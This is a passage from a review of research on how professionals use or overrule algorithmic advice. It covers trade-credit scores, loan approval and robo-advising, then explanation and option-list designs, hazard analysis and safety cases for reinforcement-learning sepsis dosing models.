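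The slider may not explain all of the improvement. Suppliers who received it also got an email, a webinar and a banner encouraging them to use their own knowledge, which may have led them to examine their customers more closely. The researchers had not registered their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

Where several suppliers competed for a customer, payment got worse with the slider. The model predicts only payment, but suppliers want sales as well as prompt payment, so they may have deliberately accepted worse payment to sell more. Orders grew 68% more in the slider group, but this figure is hard to trust because it relies partly on customers' projections and total credit hardly changed.

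### Overruling a loan model

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its machine-learning model recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The data cover 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

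Officers had overruled a recommended denial in about 61% of these loans. The rate for all applications must be lower if officers also agreed with many denials, but the company can't calculate it because privacy law prevents it from keeping records of rejected applicants. Officers also changed loan terms.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
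| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers' decisions earned about 9% more than the model's were estimated to earn, mainly because the officers lent more. Their credit lines were 27% larger on average. The officers' changes lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans.

Nobody made the loans that the model recommended, so Chen and colleagues estimated the profit they would have earned. They assumed that borrowers would have drawn credit in proportion to the limit and defaulted equally often under the model's terms and the officers' terms. Where the model recommended denial, they assumed that the money would have gone to other borrowers at the average rate. Because the comparison assumes equal default rates, it cannot show whether officers made defaults more or less likely, and the sample contained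 too few defaults to study this directly.

The officers' profit advantage over the model was larger by 0.37% of the amount lent when their written notes were long, and by about 0.46% when the notes described relatives willing to help with repayment. It was smaller by 1.0% when officer and borrower came from the same town, by 0.7% when the officer had fallen behind colleagues in the number of approvals, and by 0.23% in the busiest hours. As a group, the officers thus seem to have contributed both useful knowledge and bias. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, likewise found that using such personal knowledge led to worse loans when officers at a US credit union were busy.

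The largest shortfall, about 1.5%, was for borrowers who also had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, a distrust of algorithms that leads to under-reliance. But these cases are also more complicated, so an officer who trusted the model could still have misjudged when to depart from it.

### Correcting a few errors

The US lending platform LendingClub allows a cleaner comparison because it randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and found that those reviewed by staff paid higher interest rates. The adjustments also helped predict default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate.

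When a borrower defaults after a reviewer raises the interest rate, the reviewer may have detected real risk, or the higher rate may have caused the default. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to the platform's funding to separate these explanations, and concluded that reviewers had mostly detected real risk. They also think some of the increases may have been too cautious. A reviewer can correctly judge that a borrower is riskier than the algorithm suggests and still set the rate too high.

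In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), loan evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions together than either made alone. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gain came from correcting a fairly small number of its errors. Evaluators mainly did this by approving good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing risky approvals. When evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often, decisions got worse. This fits the earlier formula for the net effect of advice, because when a model is accurate there are few cases in which only the human is right.

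Human judgement seems to add nothing to some loan decisions. *Rise of the Machines* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm replaced the human decision instead of advising on it. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule a model. The suppliers who improved on Credit2B's recommendations probably did so because they knew something about their customers, not because the cases were hard.

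### Who gained from automated portfolio advice

D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a portfolio optimiser that works from an investor's holdings and preferences. Its users were investors, not professional advisers. Poorly diversified investors bought more stocks, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Investors who were already well diversified ended up with fewer stocks. In a 2018 version of the paper, D'Acunto and colleagues found these gains among people who had held fewer than five stocks.

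D'Acunto and colleagues reported in the same year that the software also reduced but did not eliminate three common habits: selling winners while keeping losers, buying whatever has recently risen, and trading mainly the best and worst performers in a portfolio.

An (2018), in *Discussion on “The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising”*, pointed out that these effects come from comparing adopters before and after they started using the software, and questioned how well this identifies the software's effect. People may adopt it just when they have decided to take investing more seriously. Someone with two stocks also has more room to diversify than to concentrate further, so part of the change might have happened anyway. The difference between the groups is still what one would expect if the software works, because an optimiser can fix the obvious problem of holding only two stocks.

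### Bankers with a default model

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank to assess personal loans as investments for customers. Each banker rated the risk of ten loans on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest, then did both again after seeing a neural network's risk rating. The network had predicted defaults with 73% accuracy on test data. Bankers earned ten euros for a correct recommendation in each of two randomly chosen cases.

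The ratings moved the bankers' recommendations closer to the network's, but the two still differed by almost one level on average. The bankers' final recommendations matched the network's in 70% of the 270 cases. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the network alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

On these figures, the bankers would have been right in about 36 of their 81 disagreements with the network and the network in about 45, since exactly one of two differing yes-or-no recommendations is right. The bankers' judgement changed many recommendations but did not improve them overall. But they saw only the risk rating, not the network's recommendation, so not every disagreement was a conscious override.

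In the second stage, Yang and colleagues advised the bank's customers, who had received money to invest, on ten of the loans. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, whether they came from the network alone or from bankers working with it. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans, and this left them better off.

A follow-up experiment found no evidence that people expected the banker to make the advice more accurate. They seem to have found the banker's involvement reassuring. This helped customers here because most of the advice was good, but it could also lead them to follow bad advice. Involving a human may therefore make a bank's suggestions more persuasive without making them safer.

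### A losing streak or a changed market

Professionals can abandon a good model because it has just lost money. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had little tolerance for algorithms' errors. Suppose a trading model makes money on 55% of days, and each day's result is independent of the others. A trader who drops the model after five losing days in a row has about a 93% chance of dropping it within a 250-day trading year, even if nothing is wrong with it.

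The opposite mistake is to keep following a model when the market no longer resembles the one it was trained on. Suppose a change in the market would lower the model's success rate from 55% to 45%. Five losses in a row would then be 2.7 times as likely (0.55⁵ ÷ 0.45⁵). A trader who had put the chance of such a change at 10% should raise it to 23% after those losses, so the model is probably still sound. But if a new regulation or a jump in interest rates had already made the chance 50%, the same losses should raise it to 73%.

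The trader therefore needs to judge how closely present conditions resemble the training data, and can often do so before any losses occur. The Chinese lender, for example, had let its model make every decision since 2021, but brought back loan officers in 2023 after regulators capped its interest rates and competition pushed it towards new kinds of customers. Chen and colleagues attribute the switch to these changes, because the lower cap left less room to charge risky borrowers more, and lending to the new customers required knowledge that was hard to put into data.

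### Why a profit is weak evidence of a good decision

Returns vary so much that a bad decision often makes money. Suppose an adviser's changes to a suggested portfolio lower its expected return by 2 percentage points a year, and the gap between the two portfolios' annual returns has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, her portfolio will beat the suggested one in about 42% of years. After ten years, there is still a 26% chance that she is ahead on average, even though her changes reduced her clients' expected returns.

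A repaid loan can mislead in the same way. The applicants declined in the earlier example would have lost the lender 4 each on average, yet 80% of them would have repaid, so a loan officer who approved one would probably feel vindicated. A lender can discover the mistake by pooling the results of hundreds of similar loans, but a fund manager who makes a few large investments a year may never have enough results to do so.

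### When many firms follow the same advice

Credit2B showed every supplier the same score for a given customer. Suppose 20 suppliers sell to a financially sound company, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly cutting off the company's credit. If their errors are independent, one supplier cuts it off on average, and the company can buy from the others. If all 20 follow the same score, there is a 5% chance that all of them cut it off at once. Each supplier's expected error rate is 5% in both cases, so no supplier could detect this risk by checking the accuracy of its own decisions.

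That outcome is much less likely if suppliers decide independently whether to override. If each supplier had a 30% chance of restoring the credit, six would do so on average, and the chance that none did would be below 0.1%. Costello and colleagues found that suppliers with the slider varied widely in their adjustments for the same customer in the same month, with a standard deviation more than three times the average adjustment. This variation could reflect differences in what the suppliers knew, or it could be noise.

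When many funds use similar trading models, a price drop can also lead the models to sell together, which pushes the price lower and triggers more selling. The simulated agents that Goldstein described created bubbles and then sold together, but they traded without human approval. A professional who had to approve each sale might slow such selling, unless the falling price alarmed her too.

Human investors also herd, and D'Acunto and colleagues' finding on trend-chasing suggests that software can sometimes reduce this. A widely used model could therefore make its users less likely to buy whatever has just risen, but also lead them to make the same new mistake. Which effect is larger depends on how similar investors' decisions would have been without the model, and researchers cannot determine that from one firm's records.

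### Feedback, pay and losses compared with medicine

Feedback can be slower in finance than in medicine. A borrower may take years to default, while a physician who adjusts insulin sees the effect on blood sugar within hours. Noise may matter more than speed, since one day's trading profit is much weaker evidence about the quality of a decision than a dangerous drop in blood sugar is.

Pay gives finance professionals a more direct reason to depart from good advice. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid loan officers by the amount they lent. The number of new loans rose by 31% and the default rate by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no worse on paper. The Chinese lender instead began basing half of each officer's evaluation on default rates in July 2024. Afterwards, lending to people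 from an officer's home town was no longer significantly associated with lower profit. But when borrowers had other loans, officers' decisions did worse relative to the model's, so the new incentive may also have encouraged unhelpful overrides. Physicians' fear of blame, discussed earlier, can instead push them towards the model.

Incentives can also affect what people want to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers for real loans of $10,000. They were more likely to override the model's most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that the model penalised non-White or female borrowers. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they still sought the model's predictions but avoided the explanations. People who make an override that costs the lender money may therefore be deliberately refusing to treat a borrower unfairly, but a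 study that measures only profit would count the override as a mistake.

The patient bears the physical harm of a bad medical decision, but the loss from a bad financial decision may fall on the firm, its client or the borrower. Investors lose their savings if an adviser passes on a bad suggestion. A lender loses money when a borrower fails to repay, and an applicant whom it wrongly rejects loses the chance to start or save a business. The Chinese lender usually recovers at least the principal, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to put pressure on him. A loan repaid only because of that pressure can still count as profitable, and therefore as a good decision by the officer who approved it.

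## Which designs help professionals reject bad suggestions and keep good ones?

A design that makes people more cautious about a model's advice may not improve their decisions. The invented physician from earlier follows the model in 70% of the cases where only the model is right and in 40% of those where only she is right, for a net gain of 39 correct decisions per 1,000. Suppose a warning on the screen lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. She now follows 18 bad suggestions per 1,000 decisions instead of 24, but she also rejects nine more good ones, so the net gain falls to 36. A better design would help her reject more bad suggestions while still accepting as many good ones.

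Researchers have tested two designs, explanations and lists of options, with intensive care physicians. The evidence for the other designs comes mostly from members of the public, simulated patients or mathematics. None of the studies below tested a design with finance professionals.

### Explaining the suggestion

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) presented four types of on-screen explanation that an RL model can give for a dose, each of which has a weakness.

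| Explanation | What the physician sees | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | How much better the suggested dose scores than the alternatives | An inflated estimate produces an inflated gap |
| Predicted outcome | The expected change in short-term mortality | The prediction may reflect how ill past patients were |
| Influential features | The five measurements that contributed most | A relevant measurement can still lead to a wrong dose |
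| Similar cases | The three past cases that most influenced training | Those patients may differ in ways the records omit |

The value gap can be most convincing when the model's estimates are furthest from the truth. Suppose two doses are equally good, with a true value of 60, but a few patients who happened to do well on the higher dose have raised its estimate to 80. The model suggests the higher dose, and the explanation shows a 20-point advantage. The physician cannot use that number to check the suggestion, because both come from the same faulty estimate.

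The eye-tracking results come from 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward described earlier. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, but the suggested dose accounted for nearly all the difference. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, which was not a clear difference. The doctors therefore showed no sign of relying more on the explanations when the suggested dose was unsafe.

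The study was too small to rule out such an effect. Doctors also saw the same explanations for a patient whether the suggested dose was safe or unsafe, so nothing in the explanations indicated which doses were unsafe. A better test would vary the quality of the explanations and include a group that saw none.

Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but gave the similar-case explanations only 1.4. Their ratings did not correlate with how often they looked at each type of explanation.

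An explanation can protect a physician only if she reads it, notices a flaw and rejects the advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. Participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of good advice. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

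A persuasive explanation can still improve the average result. If an explanation raises the invented physician's adoption rates for both good and bad suggestions by 10 percentage points, her net gain rises from 39 to 42, because the model makes more good suggestions than bad ones. Her harmful adoptions also rise, from 24 to 30. A hospital that measured only average performance would count the explanation as a success, even though it made her more likely to accept a bad suggestion.

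Explanations may work better when users can check them against the original evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues this for chest X-rays, where the reader can look at the image again. A physician can also check whether a blood pressure reading on the screen is current, but she cannot check how well a dose she did not give would have worked.

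### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as recording their own decision first or having to ask for the suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such steps can reduce over-reliance. It also found a trade-off between effort and enjoyment. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, adds that the benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes willingness to take on demanding thinking.

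Making people ask for advice can prevent over-reliance, but people who don't ask also miss good advice. In data from members of the public, Buçinca and colleagues found that participants with a low need for cognition rarely requested the AI's help when it was optional.

Physicians who record a dose before seeing the model's suggestion can form a judgement without being anchored to that suggestion. However, recording a dose may anchor them to their own number, and people already tend to move less than halfway towards advice. The simulated-ward study by Festor and colleagues cannot show which effect is stronger, because it had no group that saw the suggestion straight away.

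The extra step also gives the hospital the initial decisions it needs to measure over-reliance, and the mock jurors described earlier were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan alone.

The time professionals spend recording their own decisions depends on how often the model gives advice. If a physician looks after 12 patients, the model suggests a dose for each of them every hour, and recording her own dose takes 30 seconds, the step adds 72 minutes to a 12-hour shift. She would probably start typing any number to get past the screen. A hospital could require the step only for large dose changes, plus a random sample of other decisions so that it could still measure how much she relies on the model.

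### Showing several options

Tang and colleagues designed their set-valued policies for decisions in which several actions have nearly the same expected reward. If the reward counts only survival, two doses may score almost equally even though one has worse side effects. When the model shows both, the clinician or patient can choose between them based on factors that the reward leaves out.

The designer first chooses ζ (zeta), the largest acceptable loss as a share of the best achievable value. With ζ at 0.05, every dose in the set must preserve at least 95% of that value. This is difficult to ensure because the clinician will also choose from a set at each later decision.

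Suppose a patient can receive a low, medium or high dose now, and the best achievable value is 100.

| Dose now | Value if every later choice is the best | Value if every later choice is the worst one in its set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 98 |
| Medium | 99 | 96 |
| High | 97 | 93 |

A simple method would use the middle column and offer all three doses, since each scores at least 95. But a clinician who takes the high dose and later picks the worst permitted options ends up at 93. Tang and colleagues' method uses the right-hand column, so it removes the high dose and offers the other two. The rule is

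set for state s = all actions a with Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

where V* is the value under the best policy and Q assumes the worst permitted choice at every later step. To learn these values, the algorithm changes the usual Q-learning update, replacing the maximum over the next actions with the minimum over the next set.

The precaution matters more the longer treatment goes on, because losses compound. If the clinician could give up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 decisions, the final value could fall to about 40% of the best possible value (0.95¹⁸).

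Tang and colleagues proved that their method works if a patient can never return to an earlier state and rewards are never negative. Their sepsis model meets neither condition, since patients can return to a state and death scores −100. They trained and tested the model on the records of 20,940 patients. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one suggested treatment. Under one off-policy estimator, the estimated value was 91.6 for the single best treatment and 84.3 for the sets. Under another, it was 92.2 for the single best treatment and 89.7 for the sets. Both estimators depend on the same kind of records as the AI Clinician's evaluation and share many of its problems.

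Most of the sets grouped similar doses, which is clinically plausible, but some grouped very high doses of both drugs with no treatment as nearly equivalent. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the choice made little difference. Sparse data or confounding could also explain this grouping. A physician would gain little from a screen that showed those two options as equally good.

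Nobody has tested these sets on clinicians making decisions. The closest evidence comes from the six-case sepsis experiment. Physicians made no better decisions when shown options to consider or options to avoid than they did without help, and they made worse decisions when shown options to avoid than when shown a single recommendation.

In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, neither a list of "options to consider" nor a list of options to avoid helped physicians separate good advice from bad. Physicians chose one of the "options to consider" in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% when unaided, and the increase was no smaller when the options were poor. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

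This is weaker evidence against set-valued policies than it seems, because the tool did not use RL and could present opposing options. A range of neighbouring doses might be easier to use. Sivaraman and colleagues propose showing the single recommendation first and letting the physician open the alternatives, although some physicians may never open them.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A model can also give no suggestion, or refer the case to an expert, when its estimates are unreliable. Besides excluding rarely recorded treatments, as described earlier, the online system that Qin and colleagues designed has five neural networks, each of which estimates the value of every treatment. The system measures their disagreement as

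disagreement = tanh[largest value, over all treatments, of (standard deviation ÷ |mean|)]

where tanh keeps the result below 1. If the result exceeds 0.2, the system asks an expert. Suppose the networks value a treatment at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The standard deviation is 7.9 and the mean 80, which gives a disagreement of 0.10 and no request. If the values are 50, 65, 80, 95 and 110, the disagreement is 0.29, and the system makes a request.

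Dividing by the mean can distort this measure. The same standard deviation of 7.9 around a mean of 8 gives a disagreement of 0.76, although the networks' estimates are no further apart. Qin and colleagues centre their rewards on zero, so small means could be common. The measure also uses the treatment with the most disagreement, even if the model would never suggest it.

A separate set of fixed rules checks vital signs and known drug conflicts. If a suggested treatment fails these checks, the system switches to a more conservative one. The rules can catch some errors that all five networks share. Such errors are likely because networks trained on the same confounded records can learn the same false association. Qin and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic patients.

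The threshold determines how many suggestions the physician sees and how many of them are wrong. In this invented example, a model would be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. The designer withholds advice in the most uncertain cases first. The physician follows every suggestion she sees and is wrong in 20% of the cases she decides alone.

| Cases with a suggestion | Wrong suggestions | Error rate of suggestions | Total wrong decisions |
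|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 800 | 48 | 6% | 88 |
| 500 | 15 | 3% | 115 |

Withholding the 200 most uncertain suggestions helps because the model is wrong in 26% of those cases and the physician in only 20%. Withholding the next 300 does harm because the model is wrong in only 11% of them. This lowers the error rate of the remaining suggestions to 3%, but the physician makes more mistakes overall. Designers therefore need to compare the model with the physician in cases near the threshold for withholding suggestions, as well as report the accuracy of the suggestions that remain.

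The physician's error rate is also unlikely to stay at 20% in the most uncertain cases. Patients who are difficult for a model are often difficult for people too, and unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment in fewer than half of the decisions in the complex sepsis cases. If the system shows no advice for these patients, a junior doctor may have to decide alone, so it would be safer for the system to suggest asking a senior colleague. When advice does appear, physicians may assume that the model's confidence is high and check the advice less carefully.

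### Choosing the help for each person

Buçinca and colleagues used RL to choose how to help people rather than which decision to suggest. Members of the public read about a fictitious person and picked which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. A simulated AI could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request or no help.

The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received these forms of help largely at random, then used Q-learning to find the best form for each situation. The state described the participant's need for cognition and knowledge, the topic of the question, and whether the AI's answer was right. The reward was

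reward = (1 − λ) × correct answer now + λ × correct answer later without help

With λ at 0, the policy aimed only for accuracy, and it also ignored future rewards. With λ at 1, it aimed for learning.

The researchers tested the policies in two experiments with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people were more accurate with the accuracy policy than when they always received a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly with the accuracy policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone.

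The main weakness of Buçinca and colleagues' experiments is that the policy received information about whether the AI was right. It could therefore show correct recommendations and hide incorrect ones, which no real system could do reliably. Because there were only two possible answers, a program with this information could recommend the other answer whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this input is unrealistic. Their experiments show that well-timed help can work, but they don't show that software can time help this well using its own estimates of uncertainty.

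Even with this advantage, participants could have scored higher. The AI was right on 15 of 21 questions. If participants had accepted all 15 correct answers and got 59% of the other six right by themselves, they would have scored about 88%. They may have fallen short because they rejected good recommendations or because the policy did not show them all.

The learning policy led to better unaided answers than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only for people with a low need for cognition. It did not clearly beat constant recommendations with explanations in either experiment, so the results offer little evidence that adaptive help prevents a loss of skill. In the first experiment, people over-relied more on explanations without recommendations than on the other forms of help, although the researchers had included these explanations to encourage thought. When the AI was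 wrong, they were true but irrelevant, such as a note that running is intense exercise when the goal was to become more flexible.

Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, claims in an undated summary that RL improved performance more than any other type of AI support in use today, but the experiments compared it with only three alternatives: always showing a recommendation with an explanation, always showing an explanation alone, and choosing the help at random.

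### Paying for independent judgement

People may follow worse advice simply because checking it takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Here the reward is what the person gains from a correct decision, the penalty is what she loses from a wrong one, and effort is the work of finding the answer herself. Suppose she earns 6 pence for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and avoiding the effort is worth 0.6 pence to her. She will then accept an AI that is right 75% of the time even if she would be right 84% of the time alone. Explaining the AI's accuracy to her would not change her choice, because she already knows she is more accurate.

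A bonus for correct independent answers can offset the effort of answering without the AI. Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 members of the public, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they answered without accepting the AI's suggestion. The third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low.

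| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accepted where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| AI accepted where the AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Correct where people do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Correct where the AI does better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept much less advice, including good advice. Accuracy still rose where the AI was better, probably because many participants rejected its answer and then entered it as their own. This happened in 17% of answers without a bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and about 45% with the fixed bonus. Some of these answers reflected honest agreement with the AI, but several participants said they had done it for the money.

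The overall gain in accuracy is less certain than the change in behaviour. Participants were right 65.3% of the time with the targeted bonus and 64.3% without a bonus, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference this small would not normally be statistically significant, so the reported significance probably depends on how the analysis weighted participants. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and gave fewer correct answers, about 15.4 per person compared with 16.3 without a bonus (average accuracy multiplied by the number of photographs).

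The formula still helps to explain professional behaviour if its reward and penalty are those the professional personally faces. A wrong dose may kill a patient but have no consequences for a physician who followed the model. Employers can change those incentives, as the Chinese lender did when it tied its officers' evaluations to defaults. To offer a targeted bonus, employers would also need to know where the model is weak and eventually find out which decisions were right. Without that information, a hospital or bank could end up paying people to enter the model's answer as their own.

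## What assurance is needed before clinical use?

Before a hospital installs software that recommends sepsis treatment, it needs to know how the software could harm patients and what would prevent that harm. It can't learn this from a high average score on past records or a well-designed screen. Safety engineers instead list hazards, trace the causes of each and look for evidence that something blocks them. Two teams have tried this on RL models that suggest fluid and vasopressor doses.

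### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Specialists disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, but they can agree that some decisions are dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the AI Clinician for dangerous decisions, without having to settle the right dose. With expert clinicians, they defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each drug, and looked for them at 984,269 decision points in the Boston records. Blood pressures in the table are averages over the heartbeat, in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid the circulation holds.

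| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | Share where clinicians made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of excess fluid, high central venous pressure | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

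The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than clinicians for three of the four hazards. The difference was not statistically significant for the third hazard in the table, which had only 661 decision points. The test also treated each decision as independent, although many decisions can come from the same patient, so the significant results are less certain than they appear.

The clinicians' high rates do not necessarily show carelessness, because patients whose low pressure went untreated tended to have less organ failure, and their clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data, and that a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need unusually high pressure. A model that treated every low reading would do well on this test but would overtreat some of these patients.

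The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. (The clinicians' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, so either some decisions fell under two hazards or one figure is a misprint.)

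This is a modest improvement. The retrained model still recommended an action its developers had defined as hazardous at about one decision point in 52. A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend an action but doesn't rule it out. A fixed rule could block all four hazards, although it would also block treatment to maintain the high blood pressure that a patient with a brain haemorrhage needs. The software could instead withhold the dose recommendation and show the physician which rule it broke.

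Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly, because its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 while the clinicians' was about 0. These estimates are weak support because only the retrained model's score includes the new penalties, and both models' scores come from off-policy evaluation, which has the problems described earlier.

The test also covered only patient conditions that had arisen under clinicians' treatment. If physicians followed the model for a day, their patients could reach combinations of pressure, fluid and drug dose that are rare in the records. Zhao therefore takes how far a policy departs from past practice as a sign of how much of the policy remains untested.

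### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British defence, nuclear and railway projects must have one. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) built part of a safety case for a different sepsis model, a deep RL system trained on the same Boston database.

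Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant started with the ward's workflow rather than the algorithm. For each step, they asked what would happen if someone omitted it, did it late or did it wrongly. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between doses. The paper examines the last hazard. The body clears norepinephrine within minutes, so an abrupt change in dose can make blood pressure fall or rise sharply, or disturb the heart's rhythm.

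The team found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Some, such as a kinked line, a faulty pump or a nurse's miscalculation, do not involve AI. Five lie in the model's design and training. Another combines two failures, in which the model recommends a sharp change and the physician accepts it because of automation bias.

An RL model can make this error because it chooses a dose from the patient's current state and may not account for the previous dose. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, had warned that the AI Clinician might recommend sudden changes for this reason. Jia and colleagues measured the largest one-step dose change for each of 2,160 test patients. This change exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min, roughly the difference between no drug and the highest dose bin, in 3% of patients under their clinicians' treatment and 35% under the model's. They then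 added the change from the previous dose to the state and penalised large changes during training, which cut the model's figure to 8%.

In simplified form, the branch of the safety case for this hazard runs as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of a sudden change in vasopressor dose is under control. |
| Argument | Different kinds of barrier stand between a faulty suggestion and the patient, so one failure should not be enough to cause harm. |
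| Evidence about the model | Large jumps fell from 35% of test patients to 8%. The training patients met a recognised definition of sepsis. |
| Evidence about the physician | She has training, makes the final decision, and can see which measurements matter most to the model. |
| Evidence about the equipment | The infusion pump has an alarm. |

Setting out the case this way makes its gaps easy to find. The requirement that the model's jumps be "close to clinician practice" set no numerical limit. The researchers judged that 8% met it, but that is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and a regulator could reasonably reject that judgement. The chart of important measurements also gives this claim little support, because it covers only whether the model recommends any vasopressor, not the size of the dose.

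The case also included no measurement of how often physicians would catch a jump. In the simulated-ward experiment described earlier, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe suggestions, which allows a rough guess. Among 1,000 patients, the modified model would suggest a large jump for about 79. If it did so once for each of those 79 and doctors stopped 83% of the suggestions, about 13 patients would still get the dose. The true number could be higher on a busy ward.

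Jia and colleagues left the other five vasopressor hazards and the argument about fluids for later, so their work is a worked example rather than a complete case. In their workflow, the doctor enters a dose before seeing the model's suggestion, but they propose dropping this step once there is enough trust in the model. A hospital that dropped it could no longer measure the model's influence and might also lose a safeguard, so it should treat the shorter workflow as a new system that needs its own evidence.

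Habli and colleagues write that if the physician works out her own answer every time, the software saves her little effort, but if she doesn't, she may accept its advice blindly. Either way, they argue, nobody can assure the model in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician. For example, she may know that a strange blood result probably comes from a spoiled sample, while the model processes the result as if it were accurate.

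### From past records to live patients

Zhao's review arranges the evidence in a six-rung ladder: a clinically sensible formulation of the problem, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of value, stress tests, prospective study and monitoring after launch. Success on a higher rung does not make up for a gap on a lower one. The ladder is one researcher's synthesis of the literature and does not include pass marks, so a hospital would have to set its own before seeing any results.

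The first check for a sepsis adviser is whether the records include enough patients who received the treatment it suggests. An overall figure can mislead because, if 95% of suggestions match common practice, the other 5% may include every case in which the model would change treatment. Zhao asks for separate counts in clinically important states and notes that millions of records may contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state. Of nearly a million decision points, only 661 concerned the AI Clinician's third hazard. If hardly anyone in a given state received the suggested dose, the developer should remove that suggestion or go no further.

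Developers use stress tests to find the conditions under which the policy fails. They can change the reward weights, hide a laboratory result, simulate a staff shortage, or test on data from a later year and another hospital. They should also report results separately for each patient group, with the uncertainty for each. Suppose that a slightly smaller weight on lactate moves a third of patients from a low vasopressor dose to a high one. Zhao would call this a problem with the specification, and further estimates of the policy's value could not fix it. Development should stop until clinicians can justify one set of weights.

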